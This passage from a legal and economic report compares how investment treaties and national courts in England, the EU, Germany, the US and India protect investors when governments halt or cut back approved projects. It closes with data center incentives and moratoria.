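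Neither of the two surviving annexes covers Canada. Canadian investors in Mexico can instead use the CPTPP, to which both countries belong.

Annex 14-D also excludes discrimination claims about the establishment of an investment. The US campaign group Public Citizen concludes in *NAFTA 2.0 and Investor-State Dispute Settlement (ISDS)* that a company would therefore have no claim if a government refused to authorize a new mine. The annex could still allow a discrimination claim if the government closed a mine that was already operating but let domestic competitors continue.

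Even these rights may not last. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend the USMCA beyond 2036. Wolters Kluwer's *The 2026 USMCA Review* explains that any member can also leave on six months' notice, and that the agreement has no general clause protecting existing investments afterward. The Energy Charter Treaty, by contrast, protects existing investments for 20 years after a member's withdrawal takes effect.

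### India removes the promise

India went further than most countries in rewriting its treaties after it lost a case to White Industries, an Australian mining company, in 2011. Business Standard's *The big BIT reset* (2026) describes that defeat, India's first, as the start of the rethink. White had waited years for the Indian courts to enforce an arbitration award against a state coal company. The tribunal rejected White's claim about legitimate expectations because White should have known how slow the courts were. But it found that India had broken a promise to provide "effective means" of enforcing rights. That promise was in India's treaty with Kuwait, and White could invoke it through a most-favored-nation clause, which entitles an investor to treatment as good as the state gives investors from any other country.

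India terminated about 75 treaties in 2016 and 2017 and adopted a new model for future ones, according to Freshfields' *India's investment treaty landscape in 2026* (2026). The model has no fair and equitable treatment clause or most-favored-nation clause. Clifford Chance (2025) reports that India's 2024 treaty with the United Arab Emirates also expressly excludes legitimate expectations.

The treaty with Israel that entered into force on July 4, 2026, follows the same approach. Its closed list covers denial of justice, fundamental breach of due process, targeted discrimination, and manifestly abusive or arbitrary treatment. WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) lists the subjects the treaty excludes, including taxes, subsidies and measures by local governments. An Israeli company could not use the treaty to challenge a withdrawn tax break or a city's moratorium, even if the authorities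 had behaved badly.

For the measures the treaty does cover, the investor must pursue local remedies for at least three years, unless that would be futile, and then spend six months trying to settle. The investor also may not use outside funding for its claim. A project halted by a moratorium could easily run out of money before its owner could begin an arbitration.

India now wants its investment treaties to be somewhat more welcoming to foreign investors. Free Press Journal's *India Set To Revise BIT Framework To Attract More Foreign Capital* links this change partly to slowing foreign investment. A revised model treaty was still awaiting cabinet approval in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *New bilateral investment treaty framework to get Cabinet nod* (2026).

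### Exceptions for essential security

Many treaties also contain an exception for measures that protect a state's essential security interests. Its effect depends largely on who decides whether a measure was necessary.

If the clause covers measures "necessary" for security, the tribunal decides whether they were necessary. Argentina's emergency clause was of this kind. It defeated most of the claim in *Continental*, but in *CMS v. Argentina*, which arose from the same crisis, the tribunal held that Argentina should have chosen less harmful measures.

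Smaller differences in wording can matter too. In 2011 India cancelled a contract under which a state-owned company had leased satellite spectrum to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. One group of shareholders claimed under India's treaty with Mauritius, which exempted action "directed to" protecting essential security. Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, claimed under the treaty with Germany, which exempted restrictions only "to the extent necessary". White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* reports that the first tribunal attributed 60% of the cancellation to security and reduced the damages, while the second rejected the security defense. The wording explains part of the difference, but the tribunals also had to judge how much of the spectrum India needed for its armed forces.

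A self-judging security exception covers measures that the state "considers necessary". The tribunal does not decide whether a milder measure would have worked, although it can usually ask whether the state invoked the exception in good faith. CETA's exception is self-judging on necessity, but it covers only action connected with military supplies or nuclear materials, or taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A state would therefore have trouble using it to justify an ordinary safety ban.

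The new India–Israel treaty gives the state much more freedom than the 1996 treaty did. Gornitzky's *The New India-Israel Bilateral Investment Treaty Enters into Force* (2026) points out that the old treaty exempted "necessary" measures, whereas the new one exempts those the state "considers necessary", and an annex bars tribunals from reviewing the state's use of the exception. A government can therefore respond to a real threat without worrying that a tribunal will later disagree, but it is equally safe from review if it invokes security as a pretext.

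### One ban under four clauses

Suppose a foreign company plans a wood-burning power plant. The national energy ministry grants it a 20-year permit, and a minister praises the project in a speech. The company spends $80 million on the plant. Two years after it opens, parliament bans all such plants with one month's notice, because a study has linked their smoke to lung disease. Domestic owners have to close their plants too, and nobody receives compensation.

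The table compares the company's prospects on these facts and on two variations.

| Clause | Original facts | The ministry had also promised in writing that no later ban would apply | Domestic plants may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter Treaty, Article 10(1) | Uncertain | Probably wins | Probably wins |
| CPTPP, Article 9.6 | Probably loses | Better chance, but must still prove serious unfairness | Good claim for discrimination under another article |
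| CETA, Article 8.10 | Probably loses | Better chance, but must still prove a listed breach | Good claim for discrimination under another article |
| USMCA, Annex 14-D | No claim | No claim, unless a qualifying contract brings in Annex 14-E | Good claim, after going to the national courts |

Neither the speech nor the permit promised that the law would stay the same, so they do little to help the company under any of the clauses. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, it could still argue that a ban with one month's notice was disproportionate, especially if parliament had never considered filters or a phase-out.

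Under the CPTPP and CETA, the study is probably enough to defeat the claim of unfair treatment, because it gives the ban a rational basis. The company could plead indirect expropriation, since its plant is now worthless, but both agreements protect most non-discriminatory health measures from that claim. Under Annex 14-D, no tribunal would consider whether the notice was too short.

A written promise makes the most difference under the Energy Charter Treaty. Discrimination is the only complaint the company can bring under all four agreements.

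### Does the fear of claims deter regulation?

States have narrowed these clauses partly out of concern about "regulatory chill", in which governments weaken or abandon good policies to avoid claims. Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe argue in *ISDS vs. the Climate*, a paper for campaign groups, that the threat of a claim is often enough to cause this. They note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has warned of this effect on climate policy.

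There is some direct evidence. New Zealand delayed plain tobacco packaging while Philip Morris's claim against Australia was pending, and passed its law after that claim had failed. More recently, Mikhail Fridman, a Russian-Israeli businessman, claimed about $16 billion from Luxembourg, roughly a sixth of the country's annual economic output, after it froze his assets under EU sanctions. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Investment Arbitration as Ransom?* (2026), Luxembourg at first supported keeping him on the EU's sanctions list but then sought his removal, and the EU removed him in September 2026. The prime minister said the government had acted to "avert harm to the country".

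The Luxembourg case is not conclusive, because France was seeking changes to the list at the same time and an EU court had already annulled Fridman's listing for an earlier period. Still, a prime minister came close to admitting that a claim had changed a government's position, which is rare.

Many other governments were not deterred. Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco rules while defending them. Mexico closed the whole of Vulcan's quarry more than three years after the company had brought its claim, and Ontario left its moratorium in place even after losing to Windstream. These examples show that claims do not always deter governments, but the sample is biased because it omits bans that officials quietly dropped after speaking to their lawyers. On the other hand, a minister who never wanted a ban can cite the treaty as the reason for not introducing one.

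Regulatory chill can improve a decision, for example when a threatened claim leads a government to commission a study or give a company a hearing. It does harm when a government abandons a policy it could have defended, because it cannot afford even a small chance of losing. A narrower clause helps only partly, since an investor can still file a large claim and the state must still pay lawyers to defend against it. Removing the right to claim, as the USMCA does for most investors, reduces chill more effectively but leaves investors without a remedy when they are treated badly.

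### Cheaper capital and better administration

Defenders of broad protection reply that it makes investment cheaper. As calculated earlier, a 3% annual chance of a ruinous ban raises the return an investor needs from 8% to about 11.3%. If a treaty would give back half the investment after a ban, the investor needs less:

0.97 × (1 + *r*) + 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.08, so *r* ≈ 9.8%

The required profit on $100 million falls by about $1.5 million a year. But the state now faces a 3% annual chance of owing $50 million, which also costs it $1.5 million a year on average. In this simple example, the treaty just moves the risk from the investor to taxpayers, who benefit only if the investor passes on its savings through lower prices or better terms.

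The treaty creates a real gain if the state can bear the risk more easily than the investor, or if the prospect of paying makes careless bans less likely. The state's advantage in bearing risk is plausible for a large country and a small company, but less so for Luxembourg facing a $16 billion claim. Whether the treaty deters careless bans depends on whether the cost affects the officials who impose them. It may not affect a city council if the national government pays the award.

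Country-level evidence on whether treaty protection attracts investment is mixed. India's plan to soften its model treaty suggests that its government thinks it does, but investment can slow for many reasons. Brazil has never allowed investors to sue it under an investment treaty, yet it attracts large amounts of foreign investment.

The argument that these treaties discipline governments is stronger than the argument that they lower the cost of capital, and it does not require a broad promise of stability. A state can agree to give reasons, hear the companies it targets and treat competitors equally without protecting anyone from changes in the law. Closed lists of breaches are meant to do roughly this, but CETA's may set the bar too high. Under its interpretation, a breach requires procedural conduct that "shocks or surprises a sense of judicial propriety", or a measure with no rational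 connection to its aim. Ontario's moratorium had a rational aim, and the province's failure to do the research was neglect rather than abuse. Windstream might well have lost under CETA, even though the delay it suffered was the kind of bad administration that these treaties could usefully discourage.

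## National and EU courts: what they protect

Domestic companies and foreign investors not covered by a treaty cannot bring these treaty claims. If the state halts their project, they have to rely on national law, on EU law if the state is a member and, in most of Europe, on the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts apply doctrines that resemble legitimate expectations, but they usually respond by cancelling the government's decision or ordering a new one. They award money less often, and seldom award the full profits a project would have earned.

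### England: a promise to eight patients

The leading English case concerns health care, not investment. A road accident had left Pamela Coughlan severely disabled. As LAG's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* recounts, the health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House and assured them that it would be their "home for life". It later decided to close Mardon House too.

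In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that breaking this promise was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. The judges accepted that the authority could change its policy and considered its reasons closely, but found no overriding public interest that justified moving Coughlan against her will. They upheld an order quashing the closure decision, according to Oxford University Press' *Substantive fairness*. They left open the possibility that the authority might be able to justify closure if it offered her an equivalent home, which it had not yet done.

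*Coughlan* goes further than the Australian approach, under which an expectation entitles a person only to a fair hearing. But the court stressed that the authority had made its promise to only a few people, so the promise resembled a contract, and that keeping it would cost the authority only money. A subsidy law open to every producer has neither feature.

The UK Supreme Court clarified the limits in *Finucane* (2019). Ministers had promised a public inquiry into the murder of a Belfast lawyer, and a later government declined to hold one. The court confirmed that an authority may depart from a clear and unambiguous undertaking only if it shows that doing so is fair. It found the ministers' undertaking unequivocal, but held that the government could abandon it on genuine policy grounds. The judges noted that the undertaking did not promise a substantive benefit to a limited class of people.

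A developer with a written assurance about its own project therefore has an arguable case in England. If it wins, the court will normally only quash the decision, because a public authority's unlawful conduct is not in itself grounds for damages in English law. To claim damages, the developer needs another basis, such as a contract or a breach of the Convention.

### A proposal that stopped solar installations

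Solar companies found such a basis in the Convention's protection of "possessions". Since April 2010 Britain had paid small producers a tariff fixed for 25 years once a solar installation was running. The government had aimed for a return of about 5% on solar, but equipment prices fell so fast that many owners earned more than 10%. On October 31, 2011, it proposed to cut the tariff from up to 43.3 pence per kilowatt-hour to at most 21 pence. The lower rate would start in April 2012 but would also apply to installations completed on or after December 12, 2011, six weeks after the proposal.

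The government never carried out the proposal. Environmental campaigners and others challenged it, and in January 2012 the Court of Appeal held that it would unlawfully take away rates owners were already entitled to. The government then lawfully cut the tariff for installations completed from March 3, 2012. By then, companies had abandoned many projects because they could not finish them by December 12, 2011. Nineteen of these companies claimed about £195 million.

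The Court of Appeal's *Department for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC* (2015) settled the main legal questions on assumed facts, before any trial of what each company had lost. It firmly distinguished signed contracts, which were possessions, from contracts a company only hoped to sign. The figures for Homesun, a claimant that installed panels on leased roofs, show how much depended on this distinction.

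| Stage of Homesun's leases on October 31, 2011 | Leases | Installations expected by the deadline | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to customers after surveys | 5,703 | 3,415 | No |
| Signed by the customer only | 1,774 | 1,430 | Generally not |
| Signed by both sides, panels not yet running | 1,974 | 1,923 | Yes, in principle |

Only about 28% of the installations that Homesun said it would have completed were clearly protected. Homesun also had nearly 4,000 systems already running, which the proposal did not affect.

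The companies had also argued that their legitimate expectation about the tariff was itself a possession. The trial judge refused to treat an expectation as a "trump card" that could turn lost future income into property, and the companies did not press the point on appeal. The protected contracts were with homeowners and other customers, not the state. The government's assurances mattered only later, when the court asked whether the government had treated the companies fairly.

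The government mainly argued that a mere proposal cannot interfere with anyone's property, because otherwise ministers would risk a claim every time they published an idea that worried an industry. The Court of Appeal replied that the practical effect counts. It relied on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, including one about landowners whose property Stockholm had permission to expropriate but never took. On the assumed facts, the British government knew and intended that companies would stop work as soon as it published the proposal. The court added that most proposals have no such effect, and that authorities can nearly always justify those that do.

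This proposal was the exception because it did not strike a fair balance between the public and the companies. The government had repeatedly said that it would not cut tariffs retrospectively, and a minister had repeated this in Parliament eleven days earlier. Companies had invested heavily, relying on those statements. The proposal was meant to save £1.6 billion, roughly eight times the total of the claims, so the government could have compensated the companies and still kept most of the saving. The government had also barely considered the effect on existing businesses.

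The comparison of savings with claims is less persuasive than the assurances and the six-week deadline. Ending almost any policy that costs the public a lot will save far more than a few companies lose, so this reasoning alone would require compensation in most such cases. The judgment also gives governments a reason to act without consulting, although early notice is one of the cheapest ways to protect investors. Governments can avoid this difficulty by consulting on the cut and setting a deadline that leaves time to finish work under contract.

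The court held that the companies could in principle recover profits lost on the signed contracts if they proved that the proposal had caused the loss. It rejected the argument that companies which chose to abandon their projects had caused their own losses. Unlike the trial judge, however, it held that an authority may lawfully consult on a measure that would be unlawful if it went ahead, which helps governments. One purpose of a consultation is to let people point out such problems.

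A later group of renewable energy companies tried to stop the government closing a different support scheme in 2015, two years early, but lost in the High Court and on appeal. CMS's *Early Closure of RO to Large-Scale Solar PV* concludes that projects still in development remain exposed to such changes, because a right to support arises only once a plant starts generating. These companies had much more notice than the ones in *Breyer*, since the High Court heard their case in October 2014, months before the closure.

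### EU law: what a prudent operator could have foreseen

When a government ends a tax break early, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) asks a question similar to the one tribunals ask about a careful investor. The test appears in *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009). Plantanol, a German company, had sold a diesel substitute since 2005, mostly to municipal fleets and a bus company in Frankfurt. The fuel was between 50% and 60% rapeseed oil, and German law exempted that part from fuel tax until the end of 2009. In December 2006 parliament withdrew the exemption for blended fuels, effective January 1, 2007, and instead required fuel suppliers to sell a minimum share of biofuel. Plantanol suspended its business in July 2007 and challenged a tax bill.

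The CJEU held that a company may rely on reasonable expectations that national authorities have encouraged, unless a "prudent and circumspect" operator could have foreseen the change. Germany did not need exceptional circumstances to end the exemption early. The German court had to decide whether Plantanol should have foreseen the change, and the CJEU listed the evidence on each side.

Several facts favored Germany. The law required the government to review the exemption regularly and adjust it if producers were gaining too much. The governing parties had announced in November 2005 that they would replace the tax breaks with a quota, and a draft law followed in April 2006. In Plantanol's favor, parliament had reaffirmed the 2009 end date in a law that took effect in August 2006, after the draft law and only five months before the withdrawal. According to Plantanol, the local tax office did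 not know about the new rules in January 2007, and the new forms were not available until mid-March.

Some of this evidence dates from after Plantanol entered the market. Investment tribunals normally ask what the investor could have known when it invested, but the CJEU seems to have been willing to count later warnings too. Counting them is reasonable if the question is whether the company had time to adapt, but less so if it had already bought equipment it could not use for anything else. The reaffirmation in August 2006 seems the strongest point in the company's favor, because a prudent reader of the law would have thought parliament had considered the quota plan and decided to keep the exemption for the time being.

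A stated end date thus carries moderate weight in EU law. It mattered a lot in *Micula* and little in *Scholz*. In *Plantanol* it supported the expectation, but the review clause in the same law weakened it.

### Italian solar tariffs in two kinds of court

The Italian incentive cuts of 2014 allow a direct comparison with arbitration. The trade association Anie and 175 companies challenged them in an Italian administrative court. The Italian Constitutional Court had already upheld the cuts as a reasonable compromise between solar producers and electricity consumers, but the administrative court still doubted that they complied with EU law and referred the question to the CJEU (2021). The CJEU held that EU law did not prevent Italy from reducing or delaying incentives that were not yet due, even though administrative decisions had granted them and the state company GSE had confirmed them in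 agreements with each producer. The administrative court still had to verify the facts.

The ruling depended on whether future payments were property. The CJEU accepted that they had an asset value. But future income counts as property only if a company has already earned it, it is definitely payable, or particular circumstances create a legitimate expectation of receiving it. A Danish case note, MRF (2021), summarizes why the court found no such expectation. Italian legislation indicated that the incentives might change, and the contracts for plants that started up after 2012 let GSE alter the terms unilaterally if the law changed. The cut applied only to payments that were not yet due, so it was not retroactive.

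The producers also invoked their freedom of contract. The court answered that GSE had drafted the agreements and that the producers had never really been able to negotiate the terms. This is an odd reason to give them less protection, since a company that cannot negotiate has to trust the terms the state offers. The producers could not use the Energy Charter Treaty either, because it does not cover disputes between an investor and its own country.

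In *Greentech v. Italy*, by contrast, foreign investors had won a claim over the same cuts. The tribunal gave particular weight to their contracts with GSE, as Winston & Strawn's *PV Solar Investor Claims Against Italy* notes. An Italian owner with the same contract would have received nothing. This difference in treatment by nationality is hard to justify as fair, though it follows from the existence of the treaty.

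Later tribunals moved toward the CJEU's view, and the two systems now largely agree on the size of incentive cuts. In *Silver Ridge v. Italy*, the majority held that the Italian rules created no legitimate expectation of a fixed level of incentives (IISD, *ECT tribunal finds Italy's modifications to its renewable energy incentive scheme reasonable*, 2021). A German investment fund also lost, because its tribunal found the cuts reasonable, foreseeable and in the public interest (Aquino, *Italy Defeats Investor Suit Against Solar Subsidy Reduction*, 2024).

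The clause that let GSE change the terms weakens the case for *Greentech*, but only for plants whose contracts contained it. The CJEU's ruling is less convincing for the older agreements. According to the Danish commentary, the court argued rather one-sidedly that the cuts were foreseeable. The commentary adds that the result might have been different if Italy had withdrawn the incentives altogether, and that compensation could have softened the effect of such a withdrawal. *Anie* is therefore weak authority for a complete halt.

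Investors who rely on subsidies face a further obstacle in EU law. In *FVE Holýšov* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld a ruling against 29 solar companies that had claimed a legitimate expectation of state aid. Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the "Right" to State Aid* explains that only the EU institutions can create such an expectation, by giving clear and unconditional assurances, so even a precise promise from a national minister is not enough.

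National courts sometimes offer more protection. Spain's Supreme Court ordered compensation for developers of planned solar projects after a 2012 decree-law abruptly closed the tariff scheme to them. According to PV Tech's *Spain Supreme Court ruling 'oxygen' for future solar cases*, the compensation covered only the cost of preparing and promoting the projects. Most affected producers had not gone to court, because owners of existing plants had already lost cases over earlier cuts. Owners of finished plants, by contrast, had a good chance of recovering anything only if they were foreign.

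### The German nuclear phase-out

Germany's Constitutional Court examined reliance on a much larger scale in a case about the country's closure of its nuclear power plants. Under a 2002 law, each plant could generate a set amount of electricity before it had to close. The operators had accepted this in negotiations with the government, giving up permits that had no end date. In late 2010 a new government increased the amounts, which extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. After the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, parliament withdrew the extension that summer and set a fixed closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

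The operators E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law. State-owned companies cannot normally bring a constitutional complaint in Germany, but the court made an exception for Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, because the company had no other way to contest the law in the German courts. In its judgment of December 6, 2016, the court largely upheld the phase-out. It held that parliament had not expropriated the plants, because the state had acquired nothing from the operators. It also held that parliament could respond to a change in public attitudes toward the risk, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants.

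The law was nevertheless unconstitutional in two respects. First, the fixed closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use substantial parts of their 2002 electricity allowances. Second, parliament had provided nothing for investments that operators made in their plants in legitimate reliance on the 2010 extension. That reliance was protected only from the Bundestag's vote in October 2010 until March 2011, when the government ordered the oldest plants to shut down for three months. The court did not require compensation for the extra electricity that the extension would have allowed.

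This distinction is more precise than any in the investment awards. Parliament granted the 2010 extension as a political favour and could withdraw it, but a company that had spent money because of the extension deserved redress for that spending. The 2002 allowances received stronger protection because the operators had given something up for them.

Parliament's first attempt to repair the law failed, and in 2020 the court told it to try again. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, with smaller sums for EnBW and E.ON. Only €142.5 million, or about 6% of the total, compensated the companies for spending in reliance on the 2010 extension. Nearly all the rest was for electricity the companies could no longer generate under the 2002 allowances.

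Vattenfall had also brought a treaty claim for about €4.7 billion in 2012, which it dropped as part of the settlement. It received about 30% of that sum. Because the tribunal never ruled on the merits, the settlement cannot show what the treaty protected. The threat of an award probably gave Vattenfall some leverage, but RWE, a German company with no treaty claim, also received a large sum for unusable allowances. The constitutional judgment therefore seems to explain more of the result than the treaty.

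The three-month shutdown led to separate lawsuits. A court in Hesse found the order against RWE's Biblis plant unlawful, partly because the authorities had not heard the company first. E.ON sought about €380 million for its plants but lost in 2016 because it had not challenged the orders at the time. German courts expect a company to challenge an unlawful halt before it seeks compensation. A treaty investor can often claim compensation without doing so, unless the treaty requires it.

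### The United States: advice, contracts and reversals

American law divides the subject among several doctrines, and an investor who fails under one can succeed under another. The weakest is estoppel, the rule that holds someone to a statement that another person relied on. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked his former employer how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. An official gave him an outdated answer and a form that repeated the mistake. Richmond took extra work and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorized them.

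The Court left open whether estoppel could ever apply against the federal government, but observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed. The rule protects Congress's control over spending and stops a careless official from creating a benefit that the law does not provide. It is hard on people who had no better source of information than the agency. Metalclad relied on Mexican officials who said it needed no further permit. If US federal officials had told it the same thing, it would probably have recovered nothing from the US government on that basis.

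A contract with the government gives much stronger protection. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. When Congress ended this treatment in 1989, many buyers fell short of the requirements. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress remained free to change the law, but the contracts, much like stabilization clauses, had put the cost of a change on the government.

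*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is closer to a regulatory halt. Two oil companies had paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina. The leases subjected them to existing law and some kinds of future rules, but these did not include the statute Congress later passed, which delayed approval of their exploration plans. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money, even though the companies might never have received permission to drill. Because they asked for their payment back, they did not have to prove lost profits, which Eco Oro failed to do in its case against Colombia.

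Investors without a contract can challenge how the agency reached its decision. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the US Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children. The government could end the program, but it had not considered that people had relied on it when they enrolled in degrees, started careers or bought homes. An agency that reverses its policy must weigh such reliance and explain its choice. It may then make the same decision with better reasons, so the rule gives an investor time and some bargaining power but no compensation.

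US state law gives the firmest protection to building projects. In most states, a developer acquires a vested right to finish under the old rules only once it has a valid permit and has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on it. In *Avco v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a developer that had spent more than $2 million on roads, drains and other preparation had no vested right, because it had no building permit when a new coastal law took effect. California later let cities sign development agreements that freeze the rules for a project. Washington State protects developers earlier, from the date they file a complete building permit application.

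The Constitution also forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, but a regulation that leaves the owner some valuable use of its property seldom counts as a taking.

### The federal orders against offshore wind

The Trump administration's measures against offshore wind have tested several of these rules. In January 2025 the president paused new federal approvals for wind projects. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the pause that December because the agencies had given no adequate reason for abandoning their earlier practice. The Interior Department dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026).

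The administration also stopped projects that it or its predecessors had fully approved. In April 2025 it halted Empire Wind, off New York, and let work resume about a month later. In August it halted Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete. A judge in Washington let construction restart in September. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department suspended the leases of five projects under construction, including these two, citing national security.

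By early February 2026, judges had allowed work on all five wind farms to continue. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some judges suggested the government was not making its security argument in good faith. The judges reviewed that argument more strictly than a treaty with a self-judging security exception would usually allow. The companies also got their remedy in weeks, whereas Windstream waited more than five years for its first award.

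The orders still cost the developers money while ships and crews stood idle. They could not recover it through these rulings, because a court that suspends an unlawful order under federal administrative law does not award damages for the delay. Ørsted, the Danish company behind Revolution Wind, could not bring an arbitration claim, because the United States has no investment treaty with Denmark that would allow one.

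Projects at an earlier stage have less protection. In August 2026 a court let the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management reconsider construction permits it had issued to Atlantic Shores, off New Jersey (Zhang 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). Atlantic Shores had not started building at sea. The Trump administration has since asked to redo its approval of another project off Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*. A new review may not end in cancellation, but a bank is unlikely to finance a wind farm while its permit is in doubt.

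Delay can stop a project as effectively as an order. Tamborrino (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*, reports that a federal judge in Oregon temporarily ordered the Defense Department to complete its reviews of onshore wind farms, after clean energy groups complained that the unfinished reviews were holding up projects across the country. Canada had to compensate Windstream for the same kind of limbo, but the Oregon order came while the projects could still go ahead.

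The government has also refunded lease payments to some developers that gave up their sites. These refunds resemble the result in *Mobil*, where the companies got back the price of the lease but not the value of the oil. A refund may be a good deal for a developer that has done little work, but it would cover only a small part of the loss for one that has already installed foundations in the seabed. This helps explain why the developers of the five projects fought for the right to build.

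### India: holding the state to a tax promise

Indian courts are more willing than American ones to enforce an official's promise. In 1968 the state of Uttar Pradesh announced that new factories would pay no sales tax for three years. Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills asked whether this would cover a plant to make cooking fat. A senior official confirmed that it would, and the company borrowed money and built the plant. The state reduced the exemption and then withdrew it.

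In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. Uttar Pradesh* (1979), India's Supreme Court enforced a state government's promise under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, a government must keep a clear promise, even without a contract, if it intended someone to act on the promise and that person did. The company only had to show that it had changed its position in reliance on the promise, not that building the plant had left it worse off. The court awarded it the promised exemption, which protected its expectation more fully than English or EU courts usually do.

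The doctrine does not bind the legislature, and a government can escape it by proving that an overriding public interest would make enforcement unfair. In *Kasinka Trading v. Union of India* (1994), importers of a plastic resin lost their challenge to the government's withdrawal of a customs exemption before its stated end date. The court treated the exemption as a general measure that the government could withdraw in the public interest, not as a promise to induce importers to invest. In *Jharkhand v. Brahmputra Metallics* (2020), the court enforced a rebate on electricity duty that a state had promised new factories in its industrial policy but failed to put into effect on time.

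In light of these cases, India's treaty policy looks less harsh to foreign investors than the texts suggest. India has removed legitimate expectations from its recent treaties, but its courts still enforce clear promises of tax benefits to both foreign-owned and domestic factories. The main drawback is court delay, which White Industries also encountered. A right to three years of tax relief is worth much less if the courts take a decade to confirm it.

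### Triggers, tests and remedies

| Doctrine | Trigger | Test | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, *Coughlan* | A clear promise, usually to a few people | Is it fair to break the promise, given the public interest? | The court quashes the decision |
| European Convention, *Breyer* | Interference with signed contracts or existing goodwill | Was the interference lawful, and did it strike a fair balance? | Damages for proven losses on those contracts |
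| EU law, *Plantanol* and *Anie* | A reasonable expectation that authorities encouraged | Could a prudent and circumspect operator have foreseen the change? | The national court does not apply the measure to the claimant |
| German constitution, nuclear ruling | A property right, or spending in reliance on a law | Is the burden proportionate without redress? | Parliament must provide compensation or another adjustment |
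| US federal estoppel, *Richmond* | Wrong official advice | Has Congress authorized the payment? | Almost never any |
| US government contracts, *Winstar* and *Mobil* | A contract that puts the risk of legal change on the government | Did the new law break the contract? | Damages, or return of the price paid |
| US agency decisions, *Regents* | The reversal of a policy on which people relied | Did the agency weigh that reliance and explain its choice? | The court sets the decision aside, and the agency may try again |
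| US state vested rights, *Avco* | In most states, a valid permit and substantial spending | Did the developer rely on the permit in good faith before the rules changed? | The right to finish under the old rules |
| Indian promissory estoppel, *Motilal* | A clear government promise on which someone acted | Does an overriding public interest outweigh the promise? | The state must grant the promised benefit |

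## Data centers: promotion, permits, incentives and moratoria

In 2025 at least 36 US states had tax incentives for data centers, the server buildings where companies train and run AI models. By June 2026 local governments across the country had adopted more than fifty moratoria on building them. Both figures come from *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a note for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Residents object to higher electricity prices, water use, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. By one count, local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 US projects worth $156 billion in 2025. As with Spain's solar plants, governments introduced restrictions after first encouraging investment.

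### What governments have offered

Much of the encouragement is general promotion. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits for data centers and for building them on federal land. The European Commission's InvestAI initiative aims to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large computing centers. Neither promises a permit, a power supply or a tax rate to a particular company. A developer that cited them in a claim would be in much the same position as the investors who cited Spain's brochure "The sun can be yours". The Commission does not issue building permits or run the national grids, so it could not have promised a permit or a power supply.

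Statutory incentives are more precise. Virginia's tax break for data centers costs the state an estimated $1.6 billion a year in lost revenue, and several states, including Virginia, are considering reducing or ending their tax breaks. Any company that qualifies can claim such an incentive, as with the Spanish tariffs.

In its February 2026 budget, India announced an unusually long tax holiday, until 2047, for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centers. A stated end date would help an investor argue that India had made a promise, as one helped the Micula brothers against Romania. But the 2047 date is less secure than it looks, because the tribunal in *Scholz* gave a stated term little weight, India's recent treaties exclude taxation, and promissory estoppel does not bind the legislature in Indian courts.

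Government acts addressed to a specific project give the best basis for a claim. Quinn Emanuel's examples include signed tax agreements, binding permits and allocations of grid capacity. A signed tax agreement is probably the strongest of these because it names the company and the years it covers. However, a county can normally waive only its own taxes, and the agreement does not bind the state legislature.

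A signed grid connection agreement is a contract, but a place in the queue for one is closer to a pending permit application. The utility may also be a private company, in which case its written confirmation that power will be available is not a promise from any public authority.

### Ireland, Singapore and Chile

Ireland attracted data centers with a corporate tax rate of 12.5%, since raised to 15%, and other tax advantages. In 2021 its energy regulator restricted new data center connections to the grid around Dublin. Quinn Emanuel describes this as a moratorium that effectively ended in December 2025, when the regulator set new conditions. A new data center must now have on-site generators or batteries that match the power it can draw from the grid, and within six years it must meet 80% of its annual demand from renewable sources.

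A company that bought land near Dublin in 2020 without a connection agreement would have waited about five years and then had to pay for its own backup power. Its claim would still be weak, because the low tax rate was open to every company and implied nothing about electricity, and a careful investor would have asked about the grid first. A company that already had a connection agreement would have a much better case if the grid operator had refused to honor it.

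Singapore stopped new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use and began lifting the pause in stages in 2022. It now selects projects under strict efficiency requirements, and approvals remain scarce. Before the pause, its Economic Development Board had offered operators incentives to invest. Those incentives might protect the data center they were granted for, but they would not entitle the operator to build another. This is a loss for a fast-growing company, because the value of a first site often includes the chance to expand.

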